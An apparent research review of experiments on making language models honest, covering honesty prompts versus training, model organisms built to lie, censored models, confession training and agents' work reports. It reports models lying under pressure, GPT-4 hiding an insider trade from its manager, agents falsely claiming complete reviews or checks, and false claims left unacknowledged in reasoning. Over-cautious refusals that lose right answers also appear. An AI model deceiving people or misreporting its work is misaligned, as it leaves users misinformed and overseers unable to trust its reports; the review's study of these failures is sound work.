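The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so an evasion counts as much as a true answer. Suppose a model lies in 50 of 100 examples, evades in 20 and tells the truth in 30. If an instruction turns ten lies into evasions, the score rises from 50% to 60%, although the model tells the truth no more often. An evasion is better than a lie for someone reading a press release, but it may leave them just as uninformed. Anthropic similarly pointed out in August 2026 that lie detectors score only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

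### One sentence against a trained change

Ren and colleagues tried two ways of making Llama 2 more honest. The simpler one was to add a sentence at the top of the system prompt asking for a response that is "honest and truthful". The original system prompt came after it and often set up the role, so the model received a general request for honesty followed by a more specific reason to ignore it.

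The other method changed the model's weights. The researchers ran the model on the same texts with a prompt for honesty and a prompt for dishonesty, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. They then trained a small adapter to shift that activity in the honest direction without a prompt. This is close to building an honesty instruction into the weights. But Long and colleagues found that a deceptive prompt changes a model's internal state much more than a truthful one does, so the adapter may mainly shift the model away from deception.

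| Change in honesty score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | +12.2 points | +8.8 points |
| Trained change to internal activity | +6.6 points | +13.1 points |

The instruction worked better in the smaller model and the adapter worked better in the larger one, so these results don't establish which method is better in general. Neither method eliminated lying. The researchers tested only one wording of the instruction and one type of training. Because of how the score works, some of each method's gain may come from evasive answers.

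Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models follow instructions much better. That could make the honesty sentence more effective, but it could do the same for the role. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 preview of an independent project, reports seven new runs on recent models. Most still fit the old pattern of greater accuracy without greater honesty. Two are far more honest than expected for their computing power and are also among the most accurate. The preview doesn't name them or give figures, and it leaves tests of honesty interventions to a later phase. It therefore shows that a highly capable model can resist pressure to lie, but not whether the one-sentence instruction would work better today.

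Developers could also train models on MASK itself, since 1,000 of its examples are public. Scale Labs uses the other 500, which are private, for its leaderboard.

Stronger wording had already produced mixed results in 2023, when Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader in a simulation. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, often traded on it, and then hid the real reason from its manager. The researchers varied the system prompt, from no mention of illegal conduct to increasingly firm prohibitions. The firmest prohibitions made the illegal trade much rarer but did not eliminate it or the deception that followed. Those prompts forbade the trade more directly than the lie. A model that never makes the trade has nothing to hide, so the experiment provides little evidence about how an order to report honestly would affect a model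 that has broken the rules.

### Training on honest answers

In November 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared many more methods. They used model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research review, the study included 32 of these models, with different forms of dishonesty. Their most effective training used examples in which a prompt encourages deception and the model answers honestly anyway. The examples were unrelated to the test situations.

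Across five test settings, the models were honest 27% of the time on average without intervention. After the researchers trained them on honest reports about earlier deception, the average rose to 52%, according to Samuel Marks, a co-author of the study. The training examples did not cover the lies in the tests. In three of the settings, the researchers had first trained a model to lie about something specific, and it lied less about that subject after training on unrelated reports.

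The best reported average was 65%. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of the study, attributes it to general honesty training. But *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reused the study's data, says the study's best result also used a special honesty prompt. That prompt tells the model to disclose its intentions and motives truthfully in a section reserved for honest answers. The 65% therefore probably reflects both training and prompting, so the 38-point gain doesn't show how much training adds to a good instruction.

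Neither the short summary nor the later paper gives the original models' score with that prompt alone. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that prompting did better than activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. The post also proposes an improved form of steering and argues that success depends mostly on well-chosen examples and on which layer of the model is changed. A weak result for one version of steering may not apply to every version.

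Wang and colleagues also tried to train the model to stay honest in the reserved section even when it was dishonest in its ordinary replies. They hoped that in the section it would draw on everything it knew without its tendency to lie. They trained it to use a different style there, and to lie in its ordinary replies to questions that it answered truthfully in the section. Marks reports that none of this worked better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the section. When the model lied in its ordinary replies, it told the same lies in the reserved section.

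Marks also concludes that such training works only on examples where the model would otherwise have lied. A model that already says elephants are larger than mice won't become more honest by practising that answer. If this is right, a large set of true answers may be less useful than a small set of examples where honesty conflicts with the prompt.

### Models that censor what they know

Models that researchers have trained to lie may differ from models whose dishonesty comes from ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies Chinese models trained to censor political subjects. Qwen3-32B, for instance, usually makes false claims when asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but occasionally answers truthfully.

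The neutral questions in MASK would not work well here. The pressure comes from the weights, so it is present even when the question is neutral, and a consistently censored answer would count as the model's belief. Casademunt and colleagues inferred what the models knew from their occasional true answers and from facts they revealed after changes that couldn't have taught them those facts.

The researchers wrote 90 test questions on 12 subjects and matched them with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini. Another model then judged which facts each answer mentioned or contradicted. The researchers chose questions on which Qwen3-32B did especially badly, so the scores don't show how often it makes false claims about Chinese politics in general.

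Unlike most of the studies that compare training with an instruction, this one tuned the instruction too. The researchers tried system prompts on ten separate questions and kept the best one for each model. For Qwen3-32B, it included "Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information" and told the model to make honesty its highest priority. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the best prompt didn't mention lying, but told the model to be a neutral encyclopedia and provide complete, unbiased and accurate information.

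Almost every method improved on the original models, but the effect of the system prompt differed greatly between the two models. The researchers list general honesty training among the most reliable methods, but not the system prompt. For that training, they used the same two kinds of examples as Wang and colleagues: honest answers despite a prompt that encourages deception, and honest admissions of earlier deception. None of the examples concerned censored subjects.

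The largest gain was in the smaller model, which revealed 26% of the facts over ten answers to each question before this training and 73% after it. A fact counted as revealed if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. Someone who asks only once will usually get fewer facts, and may get an answer that contradicts one of them.

The new facts must have come from the model, since the training examples didn't contain them. The training generally worked better when the censored models had generated the examples themselves, which suggests that the results weren't due to a Western model indirectly passing on its views through examples it had written.

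It is less certain that practising honesty made the models more honest, because training on Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary chat examples, also made their answers more truthful. The researchers suggest that any further training may undo some of the censorship, or that practice in following instructions may also promote honesty. Neither explanation fits all the results, since training on the same questions with answers from DeepSeek made the model less honest.

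Training on the honesty examples still worked better than training on ordinary ones, which suggests that their content mattered. But comparing the honesty-trained model only with the original would overstate the effect of that content. To measure it, researchers need a third model given the same amount of ordinary training.

No method stopped the false answers completely. This matters in commercial products, where the developer may have trained the model to avoid a subject that the user wants it to discuss openly. The user's honesty instruction then conflicts with trained behaviour that the user may not know about.

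### Training a model to report on itself

A model that still misleads people in its main answer might admit it when asked. Chloe Li and colleagues tested this with self-report fine-tuning, which uses short dialogues about factual mistakes. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* describes the four turns: the user asks a question, the model's side gives a wrong answer, the user asks about that answer, and the model admits the mistake. Li and colleagues wrote 385 high-school-level questions in 12 subjects for these dialogues.

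The training carried over to much more serious matters. When questioned later, trained models revealed hidden objectives that researchers had given them, even when instructed to keep them secret. Detection was nearly perfect after training, while questioning models without it had almost no success.

The training can also make a model's ordinary factual answers less reliable. The wrong answers in the original dialogues came from outside the model, which might never have given them itself. Marks points out that the main experiment trained the model to produce such answers in half of the dialogues, as well as to admit them afterwards.

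*Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* tried to fix this by using wrong answers that the model itself had given. The side effect disappeared, but the training became less effective at making the model honest elsewhere. The post calls this a negative result and reports little conclusive evidence for why the source of the wrong answer matters so much.

Marks reports, from correspondence with one of the original researchers, that training only on the admissions, and not on the false answers, had almost no effect on later honesty. The model had already admitted every mistake in these dialogues before any training, so there was no dishonesty to correct. Training on the false answers as well may have created some dishonesty for the admissions to correct. If so, the false answers can't simply be left out, even though training on them is harmful.

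A model's admissions can also be unreliable without being deliberate lies. Casademunt and colleagues asked their censored models whether their last response had contained inaccurate or biased statements. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Asking for a confession worked for the larger model, but it raised more false alarms than when the researchers presented the same answers as another model's work. In that setup, both models did nearly as well as an uncensored judge. So a user who asks "Was that true?" may get a worse answer than one who pastes the text into a new chat and asks for a check.

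### Confessions and thoroughness

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a version of self-reporting in which the model produces a separate output called a confession. Training scores the main answer on many qualities, including helpfulness and style, but scores the confession only on honesty. If the model confesses that it cheated on a test, the admission doesn't lower the score for its main answer. The model therefore has no incentive to hide the cheating in its confession, at least if the scoring is reliable.

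The request for a confession is itself a detailed instruction for the model to list what its answer should have achieved, including unstated requirements, to assess whether it complied, and to report any uncertainty. A fair comparison would therefore test a model given only this prompt against one that has also had the training.

Marks doubts that OpenAI's results show an improvement in honesty. The model already confessed well when prompted, and training improved its confessions only slightly. Nothing in the tests clearly pushed it to lie in a confession, even though it sometimes behaved badly in its main answer. OpenAI's researchers looked for confessions in which the model had deliberately left something out and found none, before or after training. Marks therefore suspects that training made the model more thorough, or otherwise better at the task, rather than more willing to tell the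 truth.

Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu, two of the paper's authors, accepted part of this criticism. Barak agreed that the tests weren't designed to produce dishonest confessions and that GPT-5-Thinking confesses quite well without extra training. But both rejected the idea that the model had merely learned to please the grader. Wu explained that the grader used in training judged the accuracy of the whole confession, while the tests checked whether the confession mentioned one particular kind of bad behaviour. His answer persuaded Marks to drop the idea that the model had learned to please the grader.

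Another weakness, which Wu acknowledged, was that the training grader tended to prefer longer confessions. A longer confession has more chances to mention whatever the test checks for. Confessions to things the model hadn't done also became slightly more common in some tests, as one would expect if the model had learned to admit more in general.

Wu's best counterexample came from a writing task that required a set number of words in each line. A weak grader scored the main answer, so the model had something to gain from a misleading one, and the model learned to fool it. The grader caught about half of the wrong answers at first and fewer as training went on. Over the same period, the model came to admit the wrong word counts in its confessions almost every time.

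At the time of the exchange, OpenAI had not run a comparison with a model that learns the same trick without any training on confessions. Barak expects such a model's confessions would not improve. Marks thinks they might, since a model that has learned a trick may also be better at recognizing it. Marks also reports seeing no sign so far that models hide such tricks when asked.

Wu also argued that trying harder to find the truth is, for most purposes, close to being more honest. That is reasonable for a programmer who wants to know which tests an agent skipped. But being more thorough may not help when a model has noticed its mistake and has a reason to hide it. Greater thoroughness or honesty can raise the score, so the score alone can't show which has improved.

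### Do models trained to lie believe otherwise?

The results for model organisms also depend on whether those models were lying. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that clear examples of a model deceiving someone are hard to obtain. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the new claim, or learned to produce the words as a reflex. Smith and Chughtai add that many of these difficulties affect both follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?" and methods that examine a model's internal activity.

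*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, looked for this problem in seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something. For most of the families, it found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A post by the same three researchers, also called *Did you lie?*, says the models' creators had checked that the behaviour appeared, but not that the models held a contrary belief. Most had built the models to test methods for auditing AI systems, and such tests don't always require a real lie.

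If a model has come to believe a false claim, honesty training that restores its original answer has changed what it believes or knows. The score would rise just as if the model had stopped lying. A failure is equally hard to interpret, because a model that sincerely believes its claim has no lie to confess. An honesty instruction should fail on such a model for the same reason.

Cooney and colleagues' survey doesn't establish that Wang and colleagues' models had this defect, and some evidence suggests they didn't. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that when those models judged their own statements separately, they distinguished truth from lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. A model that had fully accepted its false claims should not be able to do this. But these figures are averages, so the belief could still have changed in some settings.

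The institute also trained 13 models of its own that meet a stricter standard. According to *Did you lie?*, each mentions its hidden behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it when asked directly. One avoids or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering, such as requests for meat recipes. The researchers excluded a fourteenth model because it didn't lie consistently enough. Testing an honesty instruction and honesty training on such models would give a clearer answer than most existing comparisons, because the reasoning shows that the denial is a lie and not a mistake.

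### Combining a prompt with training

Developers can combine an instruction with training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tested how much an honesty prompt helps a model already trained to be honest. The researchers trained nine versions of Qwen3.6-27B on Wang and colleagues' data, using three learning rates and three batch sizes. A higher learning rate changes the weights more at each training step, so it generally makes the effect of training stronger.

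They then showed each version conversations in which the original model had sometimes behaved badly, and asked about them. In some, the model had adopted a user's moral judgement or changed its answer to a chemistry question after the user announced a harmful purpose. In others, it had cheated on a programming task, or claimed to be human or to have run code that it never ran. In a fifth test, they asked how its numerical estimates would shift if a donation depended on them.

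The table gives the average AUROC over the five tests. For the trained models, it shows the range across the three batch sizes.

| Honesty training | No honesty prompt | With honesty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.776 | Not reported |
| Low learning rate | 0.798–0.805 | 0.878–0.881 |
| Medium learning rate | 0.850–0.856 | 0.875–0.884 |
| High learning rate | 0.863–0.864 | 0.881–0.882 |

The prompt's effect depended heavily on the training. It added about 0.08 to the scores of models trained at the low rate and less than 0.02 to those of models trained at the high rate. With the prompt, all nine models scored about the same. The paper's comparison doesn't show this variation, because it uses only the best score without the prompt, 0.864, and the best score with it, 0.884, which differ by 0.020.

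The two methods therefore overlap a great deal. The prompt gave lightly trained models nearly all the improvement that stronger training would have given them. If the effects simply added up, the most strongly trained models would have kept their lead after receiving the prompt. The original model might also score close to 0.88 with the prompt, since the lightest training raised its score by at most about 0.03. This is a guess, because the table doesn't include a result for the original model with the prompt.

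The researchers gave the model a system instruction about honesty, put a label on the question, and started the model's reply inside the section reserved for honest answers. Ordinary chatbot users usually can't start the model's reply for it. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, so the system instruction alone may have had a smaller effect.

In the three most strongly trained models, adding the honesty prompt improved the scores for detecting changed moral judgements and changed science answers, but lowered the score for predicting shifts in numerical estimates from about 0.81 to 0.77. The prediction task requires a model to know how it would behave under different conditions, which a request for honesty doesn't teach it. The paper's own method, which trains a separate role to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour, scored 0.89 on the prediction task and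 0.907 on average without any honesty prompt.

The honesty training may also have been weaker than it could have been, because its examples came from another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Casademunt and colleagues generally got better results with examples that the trained model had written itself. Some of the tests were also small. The one on cheating had only 40 items, so small differences in its results mean little.

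These scores measure how well a model recognizes misbehaviour in a finished conversation, which can improve without the model behaving any better. After the researchers trained the separate role, they again asked the assistant science questions prefaced by a harmful purpose. It gave a false answer instead of its usual one in 37 of 4,157 cases, compared with 46 before the training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 37 false answers were to 29 questions, 14 of which the original model had not lied about.

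## How instructions against fabrication backfire

Suppose a user asks a chatbot without a search tool for the opening hours of ten small museums and adds "double-check every fact". The reply lists the hours and ends with "I have verified all of the above." This disclaimer, a model's comment on the reliability of its own answer, is overconfident because the model had no way to check the hours. If some of them are wrong, the instruction hasn't corrected them, and the user now has a reason not to check them.

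### Claims of checks that never took place

A model told to verify its answer is likely to say it has done so, whether or not it checked anything. Without tools, it can only go over its answer again, which may catch an arithmetic error but can't reveal that a museum has changed its hours.

Few studies directly test whether telling a model to verify makes it falsely claim to have checked. *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (Yin, 2026) comes closest. In it, five chat models of different sizes evaluated three flawed reports. In one report, an app company claimed a satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5, although 89% of survey respondents used the app daily, compared with 22% of all users. Some runs used a plain prompt, while others used a seven-step protocol that told the model, among other things, to predict what it would find, check key results by another method and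 state the limits of its conclusion.

The four larger models added a section on predictions or limits to all 60 of their replies with the protocol and to none of the 60 with the plain prompt. But only one reply in each group contained a diagnostic check, and the one under the protocol was poor. The model calculated a margin of error for the satisfaction score from an assumed spread, got the arithmetic slightly wrong, and left the surplus of daily users unresolved.

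An instruction to verify can therefore change how an answer looks without adding checks. The experiment doesn't show that the models claimed checks they hadn't made, since including a heading about limits isn't a claim to have checked anything. It also covers only three tasks and one old family of models, and some replies that failed Yin's strict standard still contained sound criticism.

False claims are easier to catch in coding agents because software records every file they open. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of at least 100 files, such as the code of a payment service or a set of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one distinctive line from it reached the model.

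| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read from every file. Grok 4.6 made few false claims, but mostly because it didn't mention the gaps in its reviews. An instruction never to claim that unfinished work is complete could likewise lead a model to omit the gaps instead of disclosing them.

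A model can also falsely claim to have checked something it did read. The researchers gave a model a proof with a faulty step, the only step in the file with no justification, and asked it to sign off on the proof. The reports that approved the proof restated the faulty step in corrected form, and asserted that every step was justified and that the model had checked the argument line by line.

The study measures how common false reports are, but not how an order to verify affects them. It also doesn't establish whether the false reports are lies. Each one contradicted the record of opened files in the model's own input, but an agent partway through 240 proofs may lose track of what it has read. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made no judgement about intent.

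They suggest two ways in which training could produce the habit. A grader that sees only the final report may score a convincing claim of completion higher than an honest admission of a gap. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Doing the work and claiming it would then look the same in training, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. OpenAI gave the first explanation for similar claims by its model o3, and reported that rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks reduced them. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came out later, still gave misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete reviews.

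An instruction about how to do the work had a clearer effect. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, called subagents, the share of complete reviews rose from 43% to 68%. False claims of a complete review fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Some of these reviews may have lacked only a file or two, which an agent could easily overlook.

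More reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of success with the actual state of the software they were working on. In one set of its tests, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, 79%, and its written reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of testing it.

An agent can run a real check and then make a claim that the check doesn't support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to a different place from the one the user's request was tracking, so the work never reached its destination. An instruction to run the tests would not have prevented this.

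Readers have little chance of judging such reports by their wording. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what agents wrote about their work with logs of what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the requested procedure for reading files in ten out of ten sessions but never followed it. Nine people judged a set of sessions from the text alone. The majority recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the procedure.

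The best remedies are therefore mostly outside the prompt. Software can compare an agent's report with its log. When Shin removed the tools that let agents process many files at once, the share of agents that read the files individually rose from 0% to 75%. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) found that agents made far fewer inflated claims when tool responses included a note about their limits. This held for all but one type of limit. For example, a search tool that returns 20 documents could add a note that it never shows more than 20.

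### Warnings that tell the reader nothing

A model can also warn readers about its answer instead of vouching for it. The warning is informative only if the model adds it to a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose the model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones adds "this may be inaccurate" to 90% of each. Then 54 of the 90 answers with a warning are right, and so are 6 of the 10 without one. Both rates are 60%, so the warning doesn't help readers decide which answers to check.

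Now suppose the model warns on 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Of the 44 answers with a warning, only 12 are right, or 27%. Of the 56 without one, 48 are right, or 86%. In general,

odds of an error after a warning = odds before × (share of wrong answers with the warning / share of right answers with the warning)

In the first case, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 3. In the second, it is 4, so the odds rise to 8 to 3. Claude's former warning about invented citations was close to the first case because it applied to every work Claude cited.

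Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether hedges such as "I think" match a model's actual uncertainty. They asked each question 20 more times and took the share of replies that didn't contradict the original answer as the model's confidence. Another model then rated the answer's decisiveness, meaning how likely a reader would think it was, judging only from the wording. For an answer with one claim,

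faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If a model states without hedging that someone was born in 1961 but contradicts this in half of its other attempts, its decisiveness is 1, its confidence is 0.5 and the answer scores 0.5. "Possibly 1961" would score 1 if its decisiveness were 0.5. The researchers gave all levels of confidence equal weight, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5 overall.

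Without an instruction to hedge, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and three weaker models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they didn't hedge at all. When told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 and GPT-4 scored 0.58 on PopQA, but they scored only 0.59 and 0.57 on ordinary search questions. The models still hedged some answers they gave consistently, and stated some answers without hedging even though they kept changing them.

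Better prompts can improve the match. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found similarly poor scores in 16 models without special instructions. A simple request to express uncertainty helped somewhat, but no single wording worked best for every model. The researchers then used longer system prompts that described the model as very good at judging its own certainty and gave examples of phrases for expressing doubt.

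On PopQA, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 with the simple request to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Both models scored about 0.69 with prompts that gave the phrases but left out the flattering description, so the phrases accounted for most of the gain. The longer prompts left accuracy largely unchanged.

A high score means that the wording matches the model's confidence, not that the answer is right. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a confidence of 1, so it gets a perfect score for stating this without a hedge. Faithful hedges help readers only if the model is usually less certain when it is wrong than when it is right.

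There is less evidence on how readers respond. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and others suggesting that verbal hedges can reduce overreliance on a model. Smyth and colleagues cite research by Hosking and others in which assertive wording made answers seem more factual without making them so. In the MetaFaith study, human judges preferred answers written with the longer prompts 83% of the time, but they were comparing answers, so the result doesn't show that they would have relied less on the wrong ones.

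Measurements of the effect of an assurance such as "I have verified every fact" are harder to find. If readers believe a false assurance, they may not check the text at all, which could do more harm than the little time they lose to a needless warning.

### Right answers lost to caution

Instructions to be careful also make models withhold answers they would have got right. This can happen even when the prompt doesn't mention abstention. In Yona and colleagues' experiment, asking models to hedge uncertain answers raised the share of questions the models declined from 1% to 10%. The researchers didn't report how many of those questions the models could have answered correctly.

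For GPT-4o, the results of Kumaran and colleagues give a clearer idea of the cost. Once the prompt offered an option to abstain, the model lost 33.7 right answers for every 22.9 errors it avoided, or about three for every two. Suppose an error does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good. The instruction is then worthwhile only if

22.9 × *k* > 33.7, or *k* > 1.47

A wrong drug dose easily meets this condition, but a wrong answer in a pub quiz does not, because it usually has no consequence beyond the missed point.

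The tradeoff depends on the model and the questions people ask. With the warning that Madhusudhan and colleagues used, Mistral 7B gave about 28 fewer wrong answers per 100 answerable academic questions, but also 20 fewer right ones. GPT-4 Turbo gave no fewer wrong answers to these questions and improved only on unanswerable ones. For a model like that, the warning is worthwhile only if users often ask unanswerable questions.

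Strict instructions don't always cause needless refusals. Yin also tested prompts that told models to withhold judgement if information was missing but to answer if there was enough. The three flawed reports contained enough information, and in 300 replies about them, a review confirmed no needless refusals under any prompt.

The same models often answered when they should have refused. Yin gave them requests that lacked necessary details, such as one for advice on improving a poorly performing model. Under the most detailed prompt, the 14-billion-parameter version usually asked for more information. When the user said there was none and told it to continue, it gave a substantive answer in all 12 cases. The instruction to complete the task had overridden the earlier instruction not to guess.

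### Competing instructions

Many other common instructions can make models less honest in this way. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based on satirical news stories. They asked, for example, which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. In a sample answer, a model said it was Italy and described a confidential agreement between the Italian and French leaders.

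When the system prompt asked for a short answer, 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting such misinformation, by up to 20%. Correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it, so a model told to be brief is more likely to accept it. A developer who adds "answer in a few words" to save money or screen space may therefore get more fabrications, even if the prompt also forbids them.

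A user's confident tone had a similar effect. Le Jeune and colleagues presented false claims in different ways, from "Could it be true that" to firm statements of belief or appeals to a very smart teacher. Ten models were significantly less likely to reject the claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%. Some models had only one of the two weaknesses. Brevity harmed all three Claude models in the test but a confident tone did not, while GPT-4o mini was harmed only by a confident tone.

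The study deliberately left out reasoning models, which might reject a false premise before writing a short answer. It also didn't test the demand for brevity together with an instruction against fabrication, so it doesn't show whether the instruction would make up for the loss.

A required format can cause the same problem. Le Jeune and colleagues had models fill in the details needed to run software tools, such as the location and radius of a restaurant search. Accuracy dropped most when the user left out a necessary detail, because the models tended to invent it instead of holding off on running the tool. If a prompt forbids guessing but demands a value for every field, a model that lacks some of the information can't obey both instructions.

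Models hedge less when a prompt demands a direct answer. In *Demands Are All You Need* (February 2026), a high-school student asked three small commercial models 100 questions, each in three versions. One version invited caveats, one added nothing, and one demanded "a straight answer" without qualifiers. GPT-4o-mini rated the hedging in the 900 replies from 0 to 4. On matters of opinion, the average was 2.38 with the invitation, 1.59 with nothing added and 0.43 with the demand.

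The experiment did not measure accuracy, and a model can hedge less without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer 1961 or 1962 when asked for a birth year. An instruction to be direct may change "possibly 1961" to "1961", which is right just as often but leaves out the warning that it may be wrong. Marc Andreessen's ban on disclaimers could have the same effect. The experiment also provides little evidence about factual questions, because the ones it used were as easy as who wrote *Hamlet* and drew almost no hedging even with nothing added to the prompt.

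In one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that eating meat is unethical, but added that it had left out qualifiers only because the user had asked for none, and that leaving them out was misleading.

An instruction to be honest can also conflict with an instruction to keep a secret. In *Trilemma* (2026), some agents had to mislead the other side, reveal a confidential reason or refuse to explain in order to make a claim that served their task. When the researchers added a paragraph on honesty to the system prompt, directly after the one on confidentiality, the number of agents that made false claims fell from 30 to 28, and the number that misdirected the other side rose slightly.

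The honesty paragraph may have changed the agents' written reasoning more than their behaviour. The number of false claims that agents never acknowledged as false in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. With groups this small, the increase could partly be chance. If the increase is real, the instruction left false claims about as common as before and made them harder to detect by monitoring the reasoning. In the main experiment, which did not include the honesty paragraph, 18 of the 20 agents that recognized a claim as false talked themselves out of that doubt before sending the claim.

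### Does naming the error make it likelier?

Popular advice holds that telling a model not to do something plants the idea, like telling a person not to think of an elephant. If so, "do not hallucinate" might cause hallucinations. The idea has some basis, since every word in a prompt can influence the text that follows, and older models did have trouble with negation. *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* (Varshney, Raj and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and Orca 2 fabricated considerably on four kinds of task that involve negation. But it did not test whether prohibiting an error makes that error more common.

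The available tests mostly suggest that prohibitions reduce the behavior they forbid. *LegalCiteBench* warned three models not to guess, and all three gave fewer definite wrong citations, although the warning also told them what to write instead. In Shin's experiment, no agent read the files individually when the prompt used the plain wording "check these files". When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", four of the six models read them individually in 90% to 100% of sessions, Llama 3.3 70B in 10% and GPT-4o in none.

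This result can't rule out the popular claim. The agents had never complied under the plain framing, so the prohibition couldn't have made them comply less. The words "deadline tomorrow", which forbid nothing, also raised the rate of individual reading to between 30% and 100%, depending on the model, so some of the gain may have come from added emphasis rather than the prohibition itself. A model can also recognize a batch command much more easily than an invented fact.

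A better test would ask a model the same questions with no instruction, with "do not invent citations", and with "cite only works that you are sure exist". If the model invented more citations with the prohibition than with no instruction, that would support the popular claim that prohibitions backfire. Without such evidence, the better reason to prefer positive wording is that it tells the model what to do.

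### Wordings that reduce each failure

Some of the wordings below come from experiments, while others are untested suggestions based on how the failure seems to arise.

| Failure | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of checks that never took place | "List what you opened or looked up, and what you did not." | Weak without a log to compare it with. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to report their scope, and most incomplete reviews were still misleading. |
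| Skipped steps | A follow-up message that corrects the agent | One correction was enough in all 30 of Shin's sessions. |
| Uninformative warnings | "Match your wording to how sure you are", with sample phrases | Sample phrases improved the match in all four models on which Liu and colleagues tested them separately. |
| Needless refusals | "If the information is sufficient, answer as usual." | Yin found no needless refusals with this line, but none without it either. |
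| False premises accepted for brevity | "Be brief, but correct any false premise first." | Untested, but it removes the conflict that Le Jeune and colleagues found. |
| Agreement with a confident user | "Could it be true that…?" instead of a firm statement | Ten of 17 models rejected significantly more false claims with tentative wording. |
| Invented details in required fields | "If a detail is missing, leave the field empty and ask." | Untested, and it works only if the software accepts an empty field. |
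| False claims to protect a secret | "If you can't give the reason, say that you can't discuss it." | Untested. The general honesty paragraph in *Trilemma* did not reduce false claims. |
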